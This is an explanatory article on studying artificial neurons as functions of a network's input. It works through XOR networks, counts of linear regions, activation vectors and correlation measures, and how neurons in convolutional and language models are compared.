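# Neurons and layers as functions of a neural network's input

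## Neurons, layers and inputs

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small computing units, called neurons. It takes a list of numbers as input, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and returns other numbers, such as a probability for each object the photograph might show. The name comes from a simplified model of the nerve cell that McCulloch and Pitts published in 1943, but *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) notes that modern networks for language no longer draw on that biology.

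Every neuron in a network produces a number that generally changes when the network's input changes. A researcher can therefore study a neuron as a function of the input by feeding the network different inputs and recording the neuron's value for each. A layer is a group of neurons that compute in parallel, so it can be studied as a collection of these functions. This approach is common in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside trained networks, and in research that compares networks with one another or with brains.

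### Units and layers

A single neuron does its work in two steps. It has one weight for each number it receives and one additional constant, the bias. It multiplies each incoming number by its weight, adds up the products and adds the bias. The result is the pre-activation, usually written z:

z = w1x1 + w2x2 + … + wnxn + b

The neuron then applies a fixed nonlinear function g, the activation function, to z. The result, a = g(z), is the neuron's activation. Jurafsky and Martin work through a neuron with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and bias 0.5. On the input (0.5, 0.6, 0.1), its pre-activation is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.87. They use the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−z), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and turns 0.87 into 0.70. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is more common today. It is defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), so it keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with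 zero. With ReLU, the same neuron would output 0.87.

In the standard design all neurons of a layer read the same incoming numbers. Stacking their weights as the rows of a matrix W, and their biases as a vector b, gives the computation of the entire layer in one line: g(Wa + b), where a is the vector of values from the layer before and g acts on each entry separately. A feedforward network is a chain of such layers without loops. With three layers it has the form

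f(x) = f3(f2(f1(x)))

where x is the input, f1 the first layer, and so on. The last layer is the output layer and the others are hidden layers. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the 2016 textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, gives the reason for the word "hidden": the training data specify what the output layer should produce for each example, but not what any layer before it should produce. The learning algorithm settles that by adjusting the weights. Nobody decides in advance what a given hidden neuron will respond to, so anyone who wants to know has to find out afterwards.

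Hidden layers are useful only if their activation function is nonlinear. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* explains that a linear function of a linear function is also linear, so a hidden layer with a linear activation function would be redundant. If every hidden layer uses ReLU, the hidden layers together compute a piecewise linear function, whose graph is made of flat pieces that meet at creases.

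### Two networks that compute exclusive-or

Exclusive-or (XOR) is a simple function that takes two binary inputs and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single neuron cannot compute it. The neuron outputs 1 when w1x1 + w2x2 + b is above zero and 0 otherwise. To output 0 on the inputs 00 and 11, it needs b ≤ 0 and w1 + w2 + b ≤ 0, and adding these gives w1 + w2 + 2b ≤ 0. To output 1 on 01 and 10, it needs w2 + b > 0 and w1 + b > 0, which add up to w1 + w2 + 2b > 0. No values of w1, w2 and b satisfy both sums.

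A hidden layer with two neurons is enough to get round this. Network A is the solution in *Deep Feedforward Networks*:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- output = h1 − 2h2

On the input 11, the pre-activations are 2 and 1. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them alone, and the output is 2 − 2 × 1 = 0, as XOR requires. (Jurafsky and Martin present the same network with a further ReLU on the output, which makes no difference on the four binary inputs.)

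The chapter adds that other equivalent solutions exist and that training could find those instead. Network B is one:

- g1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- g2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- output = g1 + g2

On the input 01, the pre-activation of g1 is 0 − 1 = −1, which ReLU replaces with 0. The pre-activation of g2 is 1, which survives. The output is 0 + 1 = 1, again correct. The remaining cases go the same way:

| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | Output of A | g1 | g2 | Output of B |
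|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both networks depend on their ReLUs. Without them, Network A would reduce to 2 − x1 − x2, which is wrong for the input 00, and Network B would output zero for every input.

The two networks give the same outputs on these four inputs, but the formulas also accept values of x1 and x2 other than 0 and 1. At (0.5, 0.5), Network A outputs 1 and Network B outputs 0. The networks therefore compute the same function if the inputs are limited to the original four, but different functions if x1 and x2 can be any real numbers.

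### Local rule and function of the whole input

The phrase "the function of a neuron" has two mathematical meanings, and textbooks and papers move between them without much notice.

One function is the neuron's local rule, which takes the previous layer's values and returns the neuron's value. *Deep Feedforward Networks* uses this sense when it describes a layer as many units acting in parallel, each a function from a vector to a single number. Feucht and Bau (2024) give a numerical example in their course notes, *Neuron Interpretation*. The neuron's weights are one row of a weight matrix, (0.34, −0.02, 1.01), and the previous layer's values are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, so the neuron outputs ReLU(0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606) = 0.666. The calculation doesn't refer to the network's input, so the three incoming values could have come from a photograph of a dog or from random noise.

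In the other meaning, a neuron is a function of the network's input. When the network receives x, a third-layer neuron with local rule r has the value r(f2(f1(x))), so the function includes every earlier layer. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) write in *SVCCA*, a paper on comparing trained networks, that a neuron "computes a real-valued function over the network's input domain". The formal definition in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) is likewise a map from an input to an activation value. Feucht and Bau also switch to this meaning when they ask which input makes a neuron fire most strongly.

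In the first hidden layer the two meanings coincide, because the previous layer is the input. In later layers they can differ a lot. The output neuron of Network A has the local rule h1 − 2h2, which is linear in h1 and h2. But the hidden layer makes the neuron a nonlinear function of x1 and x2, which stays at 0 while x1 + x2 is negative, rises to 1 as the sum goes from 0 to 1, and then falls.

A neuron with the same local rule can also compute different functions of the input. If Network A's output neuron, with weights 1 and −2, takes its inputs from Network B's hidden layer, the output becomes g1 − 2g2, which equals 0, −2, 1 and 0 on 00, 01, 10 and 11. The output neuron's weights haven't changed, but it no longer computes XOR.

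Earlier layers also limit what a later neuron can compute. In Network A, the inputs 01 and 10 both produce the hidden values (1, 0), so any neuron that reads only this layer must give the same value for both, whatever its weights. Jurafsky and Martin credit this merger for the output layer's success, since a straight line can now separate the cases where XOR is 1 from those where it is 0. Some pairs of hidden values never occur. The local rule h1 − 2h2 assigns −2 to the pair (0, 1), but no input to Network A produces that pair, because h1 is larger than h2 whenever h2 is positive.

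From here on, "a neuron's function" means the map from the model's whole input to that neuron's value. The weights are fixed, and the value is the one after the activation function unless stated otherwise. The local rule is still called "the local rule".

### What the view is for

One use is to find out what a neuron responds to, which a reader can do from the formulas in the two small networks. On binary inputs, h1 counts how many inputs are 1, and h2 is positive only when both inputs are 1, so it computes logical AND. The neuron g1 is positive only when the first input is 1 and the second is 0.

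Trained networks are rarely so legible. *Feedforward Neural Networks* has an instructive example, a network with two hidden neurons for the function "if x then y else z" on three binary inputs. Set by hand, the neurons are ReLU(x + y − 1), which is 1 when x and y are both true, and ReLU(−x + z), which is 1 when x is false and z is true. Training the same architecture from random weights produced these two neurons instead:

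- ReLU(2.47x + 0.0000236y − 2.74z + 2.74)
- ReLU(3.62x + 4.01y + 0.228z − 3.84)

The trained network is accurate to within 1% in the worst case, but it is hard to see how it works from its weights. Evaluating the neurons on the possible inputs is more helpful. The neuron with the 4.01 in it is large only when x and y are both true, so it is a rough copy of the first hand-set neuron. The other trained neuron is practically zero when x is false and z is true, and clearly positive otherwise. It therefore detects the same condition as the second hand-set neuron, with the sign reversed. According to the chapter, different training runs can give quite different weights, and realistic networks have too many parameters to interpret this way. In larger networks, researchers record each neuron's values on a chosen list of inputs and work from those values, which form the neuron's activation vector.

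The example also shows the other use, which is to ask whether two networks have learned the same thing. Matching outputs are not enough to answer this. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, note that similar outputs can result from different inner activations, and that inner activations that seem similar can lead to different outputs. Networks A and B are a small example of similar outputs with different activations. Their outputs are identical on the four binary inputs, yet Network A gives 01 and 10 the same hidden values while Network B gives them different ones. Comparing weights directly is not much help either, because a weight in a later layer has meaning only relative to the neuron whose output it multiplies. Comparing neurons as functions of the input avoids this difficulty, because if two networks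 accept the same inputs, their neurons are functions on the same domain, whatever the architectures. Researchers have built many numerical similarity scores on this basis, and Klabunde and colleagues list studies that use such comparisons to examine the effects of width and depth and the differences between supervised and unsupervised models.

### Tuning curves

Neuroscientists described nerve cells in this way long before anyone did so for artificial networks. They use the term "tuning curve", which *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) defines as the dependence of a neuron's firing on a particular variable that the brain is thought to represent. The metaphor comes from radio, as a tuned cell responds to a band of stimuli much as a receiver picks out a station.

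The classic example is David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. They shone spots and bars of light into the cats' eyes while a fine electrode recorded the impulses of single cells. *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1959) describes a cell that fired strongly when a narrow vertical slit of light fell on a particular part of the retina. A horizontal slit in the same place had no effect. As they turned the slit towards the vertical, responses appeared and rose quickly to a maximum. A larger study, *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1962), found that turning the slit more than about 5 to 10 degrees from a cell's best orientation usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. Different cells had different best orientations,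 with no sign that any one was more common than the rest.

Their explanation for the 1959 cell resembles a weighted sum. Light on a long central strip of the retina excited the cell, and light on either side inhibited it. A vertical slit of light covered the strip and little else. A horizontal slit covered a small part of the strip and more of the areas beside it, so the effects cancelled. The neuron g1 in Network B works similarly. x1 raises its value and x2 lowers it, so it outputs zero when both are on.

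Hubel and Wiesel measured a function of the whole input, not a local rule. Signals from the retina pass through other cells before they reach the cortex, and they had no list of the connections in between. They varied the light on the retina and counted the impulses of cells in the cortex. In their 1962 paper, they accordingly define a cell's receptive field as the region of the retina over which one can influence the cell's firing, however many other cells lie in between.

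A tuning curve describes a biological neuron less completely than a function of the input describes a neuron in an artificial network. It tracks only one property of the stimulus, such as orientation, and it gives an average because a living cell does not respond identically each time. Kriegeskorte and Wei caution against treating the curve as the mechanism, since a cell's activity also depends on context and on the state of the surrounding network. Studying living cells was also slow. The 1959 findings rest on thorough study of forty-five cells, which took between two and nine hours each. In a feedforward network with fixed weights, an experimenter can evaluate every neuron on thousands of inputs and inspect all the weights between the input and each neuron.

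## A neuron as a function of the input, and the vector that samples it

Written out in full, the function of a third-layer neuron in a ReLU network is

φ(x) = ReLU(w · ReLU(W2 ReLU(W1x + b1) + b2) + b)

W1 and W2 are the weight matrices of the first two layers, b1 and b2 are their biases, w is the neuron's row of weights, and b is its bias. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The formula for a neuron in a later layer has more layers nested inside it, and if the network uses a different activation function, that function replaces ReLU.

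### Flat pieces and creases

This function is piecewise linear because every step in the formula is, and composing piecewise linear functions gives another piecewise linear function, as *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) points out. Each step is also continuous, so the neuron's function is too.

The formula for each flat piece depends on which earlier neurons are on, meaning that their pre-activations are positive. Within one piece, each ReLU therefore does nothing more than multiply by 1 or by 0. Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *AffineLens*, prove that the pre-activation of the third-layer neuron on such a piece is

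(w D2 W2 D1 W1) x + constant

D1 and D2 are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The product in brackets is a single row of effective weights, one for each input, and the constant combines the biases in the same way. The proof also covers leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope instead of replacing them with zero, but not smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, which produce curved graphs.

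In Network A, the first of the two XOR networks, the output neuron has weight 1 on h1 and −2 on h2. Both hidden neurons are on at the input (1, 1), so the effective weight of x1 is 1 × 1 − 2 × 1 = −1. The weight of x2 is the same, and the constant is 1 × 0 − 2 × (−1) = 2. Around (1, 1) the output is therefore 2 − x1 − x2. Around (0.3, 0.4) only h1 is on, so the output is x1 + x2. Where x1 + x2 is negative, both hidden neurons are off and the output is 0. The function has three pieces, with creases along the lines x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 + x2 = 1. The output of Network B is |x1 − x2|, which has two pieces and one crease.

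The same calculation works in a trained network. In *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) track which linear piece applies in each layer for a training example. This gives them the weights that a hidden neuron effectively applies to the input around that example. They also construct two different inputs that give the neuron exactly the same activation, by taking two examples with similar activations and adjusting one.

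### How the number of pieces grows

Each piece corresponds to a pattern of neurons being on or off, so a network with N hidden ReLU neurons has at most 2^N pieces, as Montúfar and colleagues note. For Network A the maximum is four, but it has three because h2 is never on while h1 is off.

In a network with one hidden layer and a single input variable, each hidden neuron can add only one crease, so N neurons give at most N + 1 pieces. Additional layers can raise this number much further. Montúfar and colleagues explain this by comparing a layer to a fold. A layer can send several regions of its input to the same values, and whatever the later layers compute from those values then appears in all of these regions.

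For example, the function t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 as x goes from 0.5 to 1, so it folds the interval in half. If a second copy of t takes the first copy's output as its input, the result has two peaks and four pieces. Ten copies in a row need 20 hidden neurons and give 1,024 pieces between 0 and 1, whereas 20 neurons in one layer would give at most 21. The 2023 survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* describes a more general construction in which L layers of n neurons give n^L pieces.

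Ordinary networks seem to fall far short of these numbers. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that when the weights and biases are random, the average number of pieces along a line segment is roughly proportional to the number of neurons. A neuron adds a crease only where its pre-activation crosses zero, and with typical random weights this happens only a few times along the segment. Hanin and Rolnick also trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and counted the pieces along lines through the input space. The count began at about one per neuron and stayed within a small factor of that throughout training.

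They also took a network built to produce a sawtooth, much like the copies of t above, and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases. Most of the teeth disappeared. Montúfar and colleagues had argued that their high counts survive small changes to the weights, which is true if the changes are small enough. But they acknowledged that the probability of getting such weights may be very small, and the later experiments suggest that it is.

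Wei and colleagues counted the pieces of small trained networks exactly, within a box where every input runs from −1 to 1. Their results include several networks with the same number of hidden neurons in different arrangements:

| Hidden neurons | Arrangement | Pieces with 3 inputs | Pieces with 4 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | one layer of 32 | 1,864 | 10,663 |
| 32 | two layers of 16 | 1,077 | 11,937 |
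| 64 | one layer of 64 | 15,800 | 188,312 |
| 64 | two layers of 32 | 12,442 | 256,653 |
| 64 | four layers of 16 | 10,524 | 163,502 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that depth increases the number of pieces, and it does if each new layer brings new neurons. 

When the total number of neurons is held fixed, however, the deeper networks have fewer pieces than the single layer in all three comparisons with three inputs and in one of the three with four inputs. The comparison is rough because the networks may not all have been trained on the same data, but it fits Hanin and Rolnick's finding that the number of neurons matters more than their arrangement.

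The number of pieces also depends on the training method. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (Muthivhi and van Zyl, 2026) reports between about 3,600 and 9,700 pieces for one architecture trained in four ways on a simple dataset with two inputs.

These counts are for whole networks. A neuron in the first hidden layer still has only two pieces, but a list of formulas soon becomes useless for describing later neurons. Wei and colleagues counted 2,149,855 pieces in a network with five inputs and a single layer of 64 neurons.

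### From a lookup table to a vector

Another way to describe a function is to list its values. Raghu and colleagues begin with this idea in their paper on comparing networks, noting that a lookup table with a neuron's value for every possible input would be "a complete portrayal of that neuron's functional form". For XOR on binary inputs, the table has four rows. If the inputs can be any real numbers, it has infinitely many. Even for digit images of 784 pixels with 256 brightness levels each, the number of rows would have 1,889 digits.

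Raghu and colleagues add that such a table would be hard to interpret even if someone had it, because nearly all of its rows would be random noise. They want to know how a neuron responds to a particular kind of data, such as natural images, so they replace the table with the neuron's values on a finite set of inputs from the training or validation data. This list of values is the neuron's activation vector, and the set of inputs is the probe dataset.

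Over the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, in that order, the hidden neurons of the two XOR networks have these activation vectors:

- h1 = (0, 1, 1, 2)
- h2 = (0, 0, 0, 1)
- g1 = (0, 0, 1, 0)
- g2 = (0, 1, 0, 0)

Arithmetic on the functions carries over to the vectors. The output of Network A is h1 − 2h2, and the same calculation on the vectors gives (0, 1, 1, 0). For Network B, g1 + g2 also gives (0, 1, 1, 0). The inputs can be in any order, as long as the order is the same for every neuron being compared.

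### Rows and columns

A layer's representation matrix consists of its neurons' activation vectors placed side by side. Each column holds one neuron's values on all the inputs, and each row, called an instance representation here, holds all the neurons' values on one input. For Network A's hidden layer, the columns are h1 and h2, and the rows are (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1).

Much interpretability writing uses "activation vector" for a row. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) does so when discussing how a network represents the properties of an input. Raghu and colleagues warn their readers that they mean a column. The vector's length usually shows which one an author means. A row has one entry for each neuron in the layer, regardless of the size of the probe dataset, while a column gets another entry with every new input.

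### Inner products of vectors and of functions

To measure how much two neurons' functions agree, researchers usually start with the inner product of their activation vectors, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. For h1 and h2, the inner product is 0 × 0 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2.

This number would grow with the size of the probe dataset, so it makes sense to divide it by m, the number of inputs. The result estimates a property of the functions themselves. Suppose that inputs come from a distribution with density p. The inner product of two functions φ and ψ under this distribution is

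⟨φ, ψ⟩ = ∫ p(x) φ(x) ψ(x) dx

In words, it is the average of φ(x)ψ(x) over all inputs, weighted by how likely each input is. Nobody can calculate it directly for natural images, because nobody has a formula for p. But it is possible to draw images s1, …, sm independently from the distribution. Each product φ(si)ψ(si) then has the expected value ⟨φ, ψ⟩, and so does the mean of all m products:

⟨φ, ψ⟩ ≈ (1/m) (φ(s1)ψ(s1) + … + φ(sm)ψ(sm))

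The sum on the right is the inner product of the two activation vectors. As long as the products have a finite variance, the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so halving it takes four times as many inputs. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues give this argument for layers, where the inner product also sums over neurons, in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021). They note that the formula is exact if the distribution consists of m equally likely inputs and the probe dataset contains all of them.

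If the four binary inputs are equally likely, the inner product of h1 and h2 is therefore exactly 2/4 = 0.5. If the inputs are spread evenly over the square where x1 and x2 run from 0 to 1, the inner product is an integral equal to 0.25. Both neurons are large near the corner 11, which is a quarter of the four-input dataset, but the region near that corner covers very little of the square. An inner product depends on how the inputs are distributed as well as on the neurons.

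The number of inputs needed depends on the quantity being estimated. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* gives an error bound for a simple case, the share of inputs on which a neuron with yes-or-no values agrees with a human concept. With 10,000 independent inputs, the measured share is within about 0.014 of the true share with at least 95% probability. With 100 inputs, the margin is ten times as wide. Comparing entire layers can require more data. When Williams and colleagues compared convolutional layers of two image classifiers, one of their distances was still rising after they had used all 10,000 test images.

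### Centring and correlation

An inner product also depends on a neuron's scale and baseline, which are partly arbitrary. Doubling h2 and changing its outgoing weight from −2 to −1 leaves the output of Network A unchanged but doubles h2's inner product with every other neuron. Similarly, the next layer's biases can cancel a constant added to a neuron's value.

Pearson correlation removes both effects. The first step is centring, which subtracts a vector's mean from each of its entries. The mean of h1 is 1 and the mean of h2 is 0.25, so the centred vectors are

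- h1: (−1, 0, 0, 1)
- h2: (−0.25, −0.25, −0.25, 0.75)

The second step is to divide their inner product by the product of their lengths, which gives the cosine of the angle between them. The inner product is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The lengths are √2 and √0.75, or about 1.41 and 0.87, so the correlation is 1/1.22 = 0.82.

h1 and h2 happen to have the same cosine with and without centring, so the neurons of Network B show the effect of centring better. At least one of g1 and g2 is always zero, so their inner product and cosine are both 0. After centring, the cosine is −0.33, because each neuron is below its average when the other is on. Which cosine is more useful depends on whether zero has a special meaning. For a ReLU neuron it arguably does, since zero means the neuron is off. Williams and colleagues describe centring as typical but not strictly required.

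Correlation is undefined for a neuron whose value never changes on the probe dataset, because its centred vector has length zero. This would happen to h2 if the dataset contained only 00, 01 and 10, and h2 would look dead even though it responds to 11.

### Differences outside the sample

Two neurons with identical activation vectors can compute different functions. The output neurons of Networks A and B both have the vector (0, 1, 1, 0), so their correlation is 1. But at the input (2, 0), Network A outputs 2 − 2 × 1 = 0 and Network B outputs 2.

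Adding more probe inputs doesn't necessarily reveal the difference. Inside the square whose corners are the four binary inputs, the outputs differ by twice the distance to the nearest edge, so the gap grows from 0 on the edges to 1 at the centre, (0.5, 0.5). A thousand probe inputs along the edges would still give a correlation of 1, while inputs spread evenly over the whole square give a correlation of 0.5.

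Larger networks leave even more room for such differences. A probe dataset of 10,000 inputs can reach at most 10,000 pieces of a network, which is less than 0.5% of the 2,149,855 pieces in the five-input example above. Hanin and Rolnick also found that creases are close to typical inputs. In their digit networks, the average distance from an input to the nearest crease was roughly 1 divided by the number of neurons. Neighbouring pieces meet without a jump, and a function with moderate effective weights cannot change much over a short distance, so the differences are limited near the sampled inputs but not far from them.

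This may not matter for Raghu and colleagues' purpose. If the question is how two neurons respond to natural photographs, their values on random noise are irrelevant. But the conclusion then applies only to inputs like those in the probe dataset. Neurons that agree on those inputs may still compute different functions and disagree on unfamiliar data.

### Directions, probes and sparse autoencoder features

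Any weighted sum of a layer's neurons is also a function that assigns one number to each input. Researchers call such a sum a direction, because its weights define a direction in the space of instance representations. Multiplying the representation matrix by the weights gives the direction's activation vector.

In Network A, for example, the direction h1 − h2 has the vector (0, 1, 1, 1), which is logical OR, although no hidden neuron computes OR. In Network B, g1 − g2 equals x1 − x2 for every input. Even a layer with two neurons has infinitely many directions, but none in Network A's hidden layer separates 01 from 10.

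*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations* extends its definition of a neuron's function to several other objects, including these:

- A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a layer's values to predict some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. Its score is a weighted sum of the neurons plus a constant.
- A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that learns to rebuild a layer's values from a longer list of numbers, only a few of which are non-zero for any given input. Each number on the list is one of its features. It is usually a weighted sum of the neurons followed by an activation function, so it resembles a neuron in an extra layer.

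All of these have activation vectors, inner products and correlations in the same sense that neurons do. A researcher can therefore correlate a sparse autoencoder feature from one network with a neuron from another, as long as both networks receive the same inputs. A neuron is part of the network, whereas a probe or an autoencoder also depends on the data and training method the researcher chose. A successful probe shows that a property can be read from the layer, but not that the network uses it.

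### Why not every function is a feature

Interpretability researchers often say that a network represents "features" of its input, such as a curve or a dog's snout. Elhage and colleagues find the simplest definition of a feature, any function of the input, too broad for what they want to describe. The properties they have in mind seem to be basic abstractions for reasoning about the data, and the same ones form reliably in different models. It also seems possible to tell a feature from a blend of several. Functions that detect cats and cars would each count as features, but their sum ("cat + car") and difference ("cat − car") would not.

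Functions and vectors alone do not determine which features are basic and which are mixtures. Adding "cat + car" to "cat − car" and halving the result gives "cat", so each pair is a mixture of the other. Likewise, in Network B, XOR is the sum of g1 and g2, but g1 is also half the sum of XOR and x1 − x2. A researcher needs another reason to call one pair basic, such as evidence that the pair recurs across models.

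Elhage and colleagues also consider defining features as properties that humans can understand. They object that a network might discover something real that nobody understands yet, such as a chemical structure that helps to predict how proteins fold. They settle on defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular and say they are not overly attached to it. It is also hard to apply, because it refers to networks that may not exist.

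A later criticism is that a layer need not have one correct list of features. Suppose a network sorts documents that are in French or German and are printed or handwritten. One description of a layer has two features, language and medium. Another has four, one for each combination, and a third could have a separate feature for every document. All three may fit the recorded activations. The four-feature description can be useful for checking the network's behaviour case by case, even if the network computes language and medium separately. But that description may give wrong predictions for a new kind of document, such as a printed page with handwritten notes in the margin.

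## Neurons that give several values for one input

In the two XOR networks, every neuron has one value for each input. Most networks for images, text and time series apply the same weights at many positions in an image or sequence, and each application produces another value. To get one value per input, a researcher has to combine these values or change what counts as a neuron or an input.

### Channels in convolutional networks

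A convolutional layer applies a small set of weights, called a filter, to every patch of an image. The results form a grid with one value per patch, called a feature map. The part of the layer that produces this map is called a channel.

The neuron g1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) from Network B can serve as a filter. If it moves along the rows of a black-and-white image, it outputs 1 wherever a white pixel (1) has a black pixel (0) to its right. An image with two rows of three pixels has room for two positions in each row, so the channel produces a 2-by-2 map:

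| Image | Pixels (top row, bottom row) | Map (top row, bottom row) | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100, 000 | 10, 00 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Q | 000, 110 | 00, 01 | 0.25 | 1 |
| R | 100, 100 | 10, 10 | 0.5 | 1 |

Feucht and Bau note that researchers disagree about whether "neuron" means the whole channel or one position in its map. The activation vectors for P, Q and R depend on the convention:

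- Pooling replaces each map with a single number. The average gives the vector (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) and the maximum gives (1, 1, 1).
- Flattening treats every position as a separate neuron. This gives four vectors: (1, 0, 1) for the top left, (0, 0, 0) for the top right, (0, 0, 1) for the bottom left and (0, 1, 0) for the bottom right.
- Treating every patch as a separate data point gives one vector with twelve entries: (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0).

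According to *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, researchers who match neurons with human concepts often pool a neuron's values for an image into one number, such as their maximum or average. The maximum shows whether a pattern occurs anywhere in the image, while the average also depends on how much of the image contains it. Neither shows where the pattern is. Here the maximum is the same for all three images, so its correlation with any other neuron is undefined.

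Raghu and colleagues choose between the other two conventions according to which layers they are comparing. When they compare the same layer in two training runs, or at two stages of one run, they treat patches as data points. A layer with c channels and h × w maps then has c activation vectors, each with h × w entries per image. The entries correspond because matching positions in the two versions of the layer receive the same patch. Positions in different layers have no such natural pairing, so Raghu and colleagues instead flatten the maps into h × w × c neurons, each with one entry per image. The vectors then have the same length in every layer.

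Flattening a layer with 64 channels and maps of 32 by 32 produces 65,536 neurons, more than the number of images in many probe datasets. Raghu and colleagues reduce the computation by applying a Fourier transform to each channel, which splits the problem into one small block for each spatial frequency. They prove that this method is exact if the dataset contains every shifted copy of every image and the earlier layers treat opposite edges of the image as joined.

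### A metric that keeps positions in place

Williams and colleagues point out that flattening also generally makes similarity scores independent of the arrangement of the image, because it turns every position into a neuron. The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so similarity scores generally don't depend on it. Many scores are also unchanged by rotations, which replace the neurons with weighted sums of them in a way that preserves all distances between rows of the representation matrix.

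Suppose a second network has a channel with the same maps as above, but with the top-left and bottom-right values swapped. Flattening gives the same four activation vectors in a different order, so the two channels are identical under a score that ignores order. Their pooled averages are also identical. With patches as data points, however, the second channel's vector is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1), and its correlation with the first channel's vector is −0.125.

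The convolutional metric of Williams and colleagues uses patches as rows and channels as columns. It allows a rotation of the channels, if it is the same at every position, and a shift of the whole map sideways or up and down, with values that leave one edge reappearing at the opposite edge. No such shift turns the first channel's maps into the second's. In a demonstration with images of handwritten digits, flattened scores did not distinguish scrambled images from intact ones. The convolutional metric did, and it was still unaffected by a shift of the entire image.

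Trying every shift takes a lot of computation, and Williams and colleagues found that the best shift between trained networks was usually close to zero, so they also offer a version without shifts. This version uses the same matrix as Raghu and colleagues' method for comparing the same layer. It needs fewer images than flattening to reach a stable value, but both layers must have maps of the same height and width.

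### Language models and text prefixes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a causal language model, the usual kind for generating text, every neuron has a value at every token, which depends only on that token and the ones before it. The neuron is therefore a single-valued function of a prefix, the text from the beginning through a given token. A text of 500 tokens contains 500 prefixes. In "The bank raised its rates" and "The bank of the river", a neuron has the same value at "bank" because the prefix is "The bank" in both.

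Strictly speaking, the function takes a sequence of tokens, and the same characters can be split into tokens in several ways. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) describes a way to measure how much the choice of split changes a layer's values. For each of the 1,000 most common English words, it draws 50 splits and compares the layer's values at the last token with those for the standard split.

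Researchers can use every token as a data point or reduce each text to one data point. Suppose that a neuron has the values 0, 5 and 1 on the tokens of one text and 0 and 3 on the tokens of another. With every token as a data point, its activation vector is (0, 5, 1, 0, 3). With only the last token of each text, the vector is (1, 3), so the second text has the higher value. With the average over each text, it is (2, 1.5), so the first text does.

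Comparisons of individual neurons usually keep every token. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) correlated neurons over 100 million tokens, and the follow-up *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) used 5 million. Recent comparisons of whole layers often keep every token too. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) and *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) both stack all token positions as rows before calculating centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similar two layers are. The 2026 paper leaves out padding, the filler tokens added to make texts equal in length.

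For questions about whole problems or sentences, one row per text is more natural. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares 14 language models at the last token of each problem. In a causal model, only the last token's values can depend on the whole text, but they may also reflect details of how the text ends. In *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025) dropped the last two tokens of every sentence because these were consistently punctuation and would have made unrelated sentences look alike.

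Acevedo and colleagues then tested which summary of a sentence best captures its meaning. They gave the model DeepSeek-V3 English sentences and their Italian translations. For each English sentence, they found the other English sentence with the most similar values in a given layer, and checked whether the Italian translations of the two were also similar. Using several tokens worked much better than using only the last one. In deep layers, averaging the tokens' values also worked better than joining them end to end, which preserves their order. They suggest that averaging helps because it removes information about position that has little to do with meaning.

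Averaging doesn't always help, though. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) asked the model Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes in 1,024 picture captions. They compared the values in its final layer with an image model's values for the pictures. The average over the prompt's tokens did no better than the best single tokens near the end of the prompt. For the text the model generated, the average did better than any single token, and scored 0.410 against 0.184 for the prompt.

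The two papers' results for input text differ, but so do their methods. Wang and colleagues used images as the reference and looked mainly at the final layer, whereas Acevedo and colleagues compared translations and found the best matches in the middle layers. Wang and colleagues also began every prompt with the same instruction. Because the caption came after it, each neuron's values on the instruction were the same for every caption.

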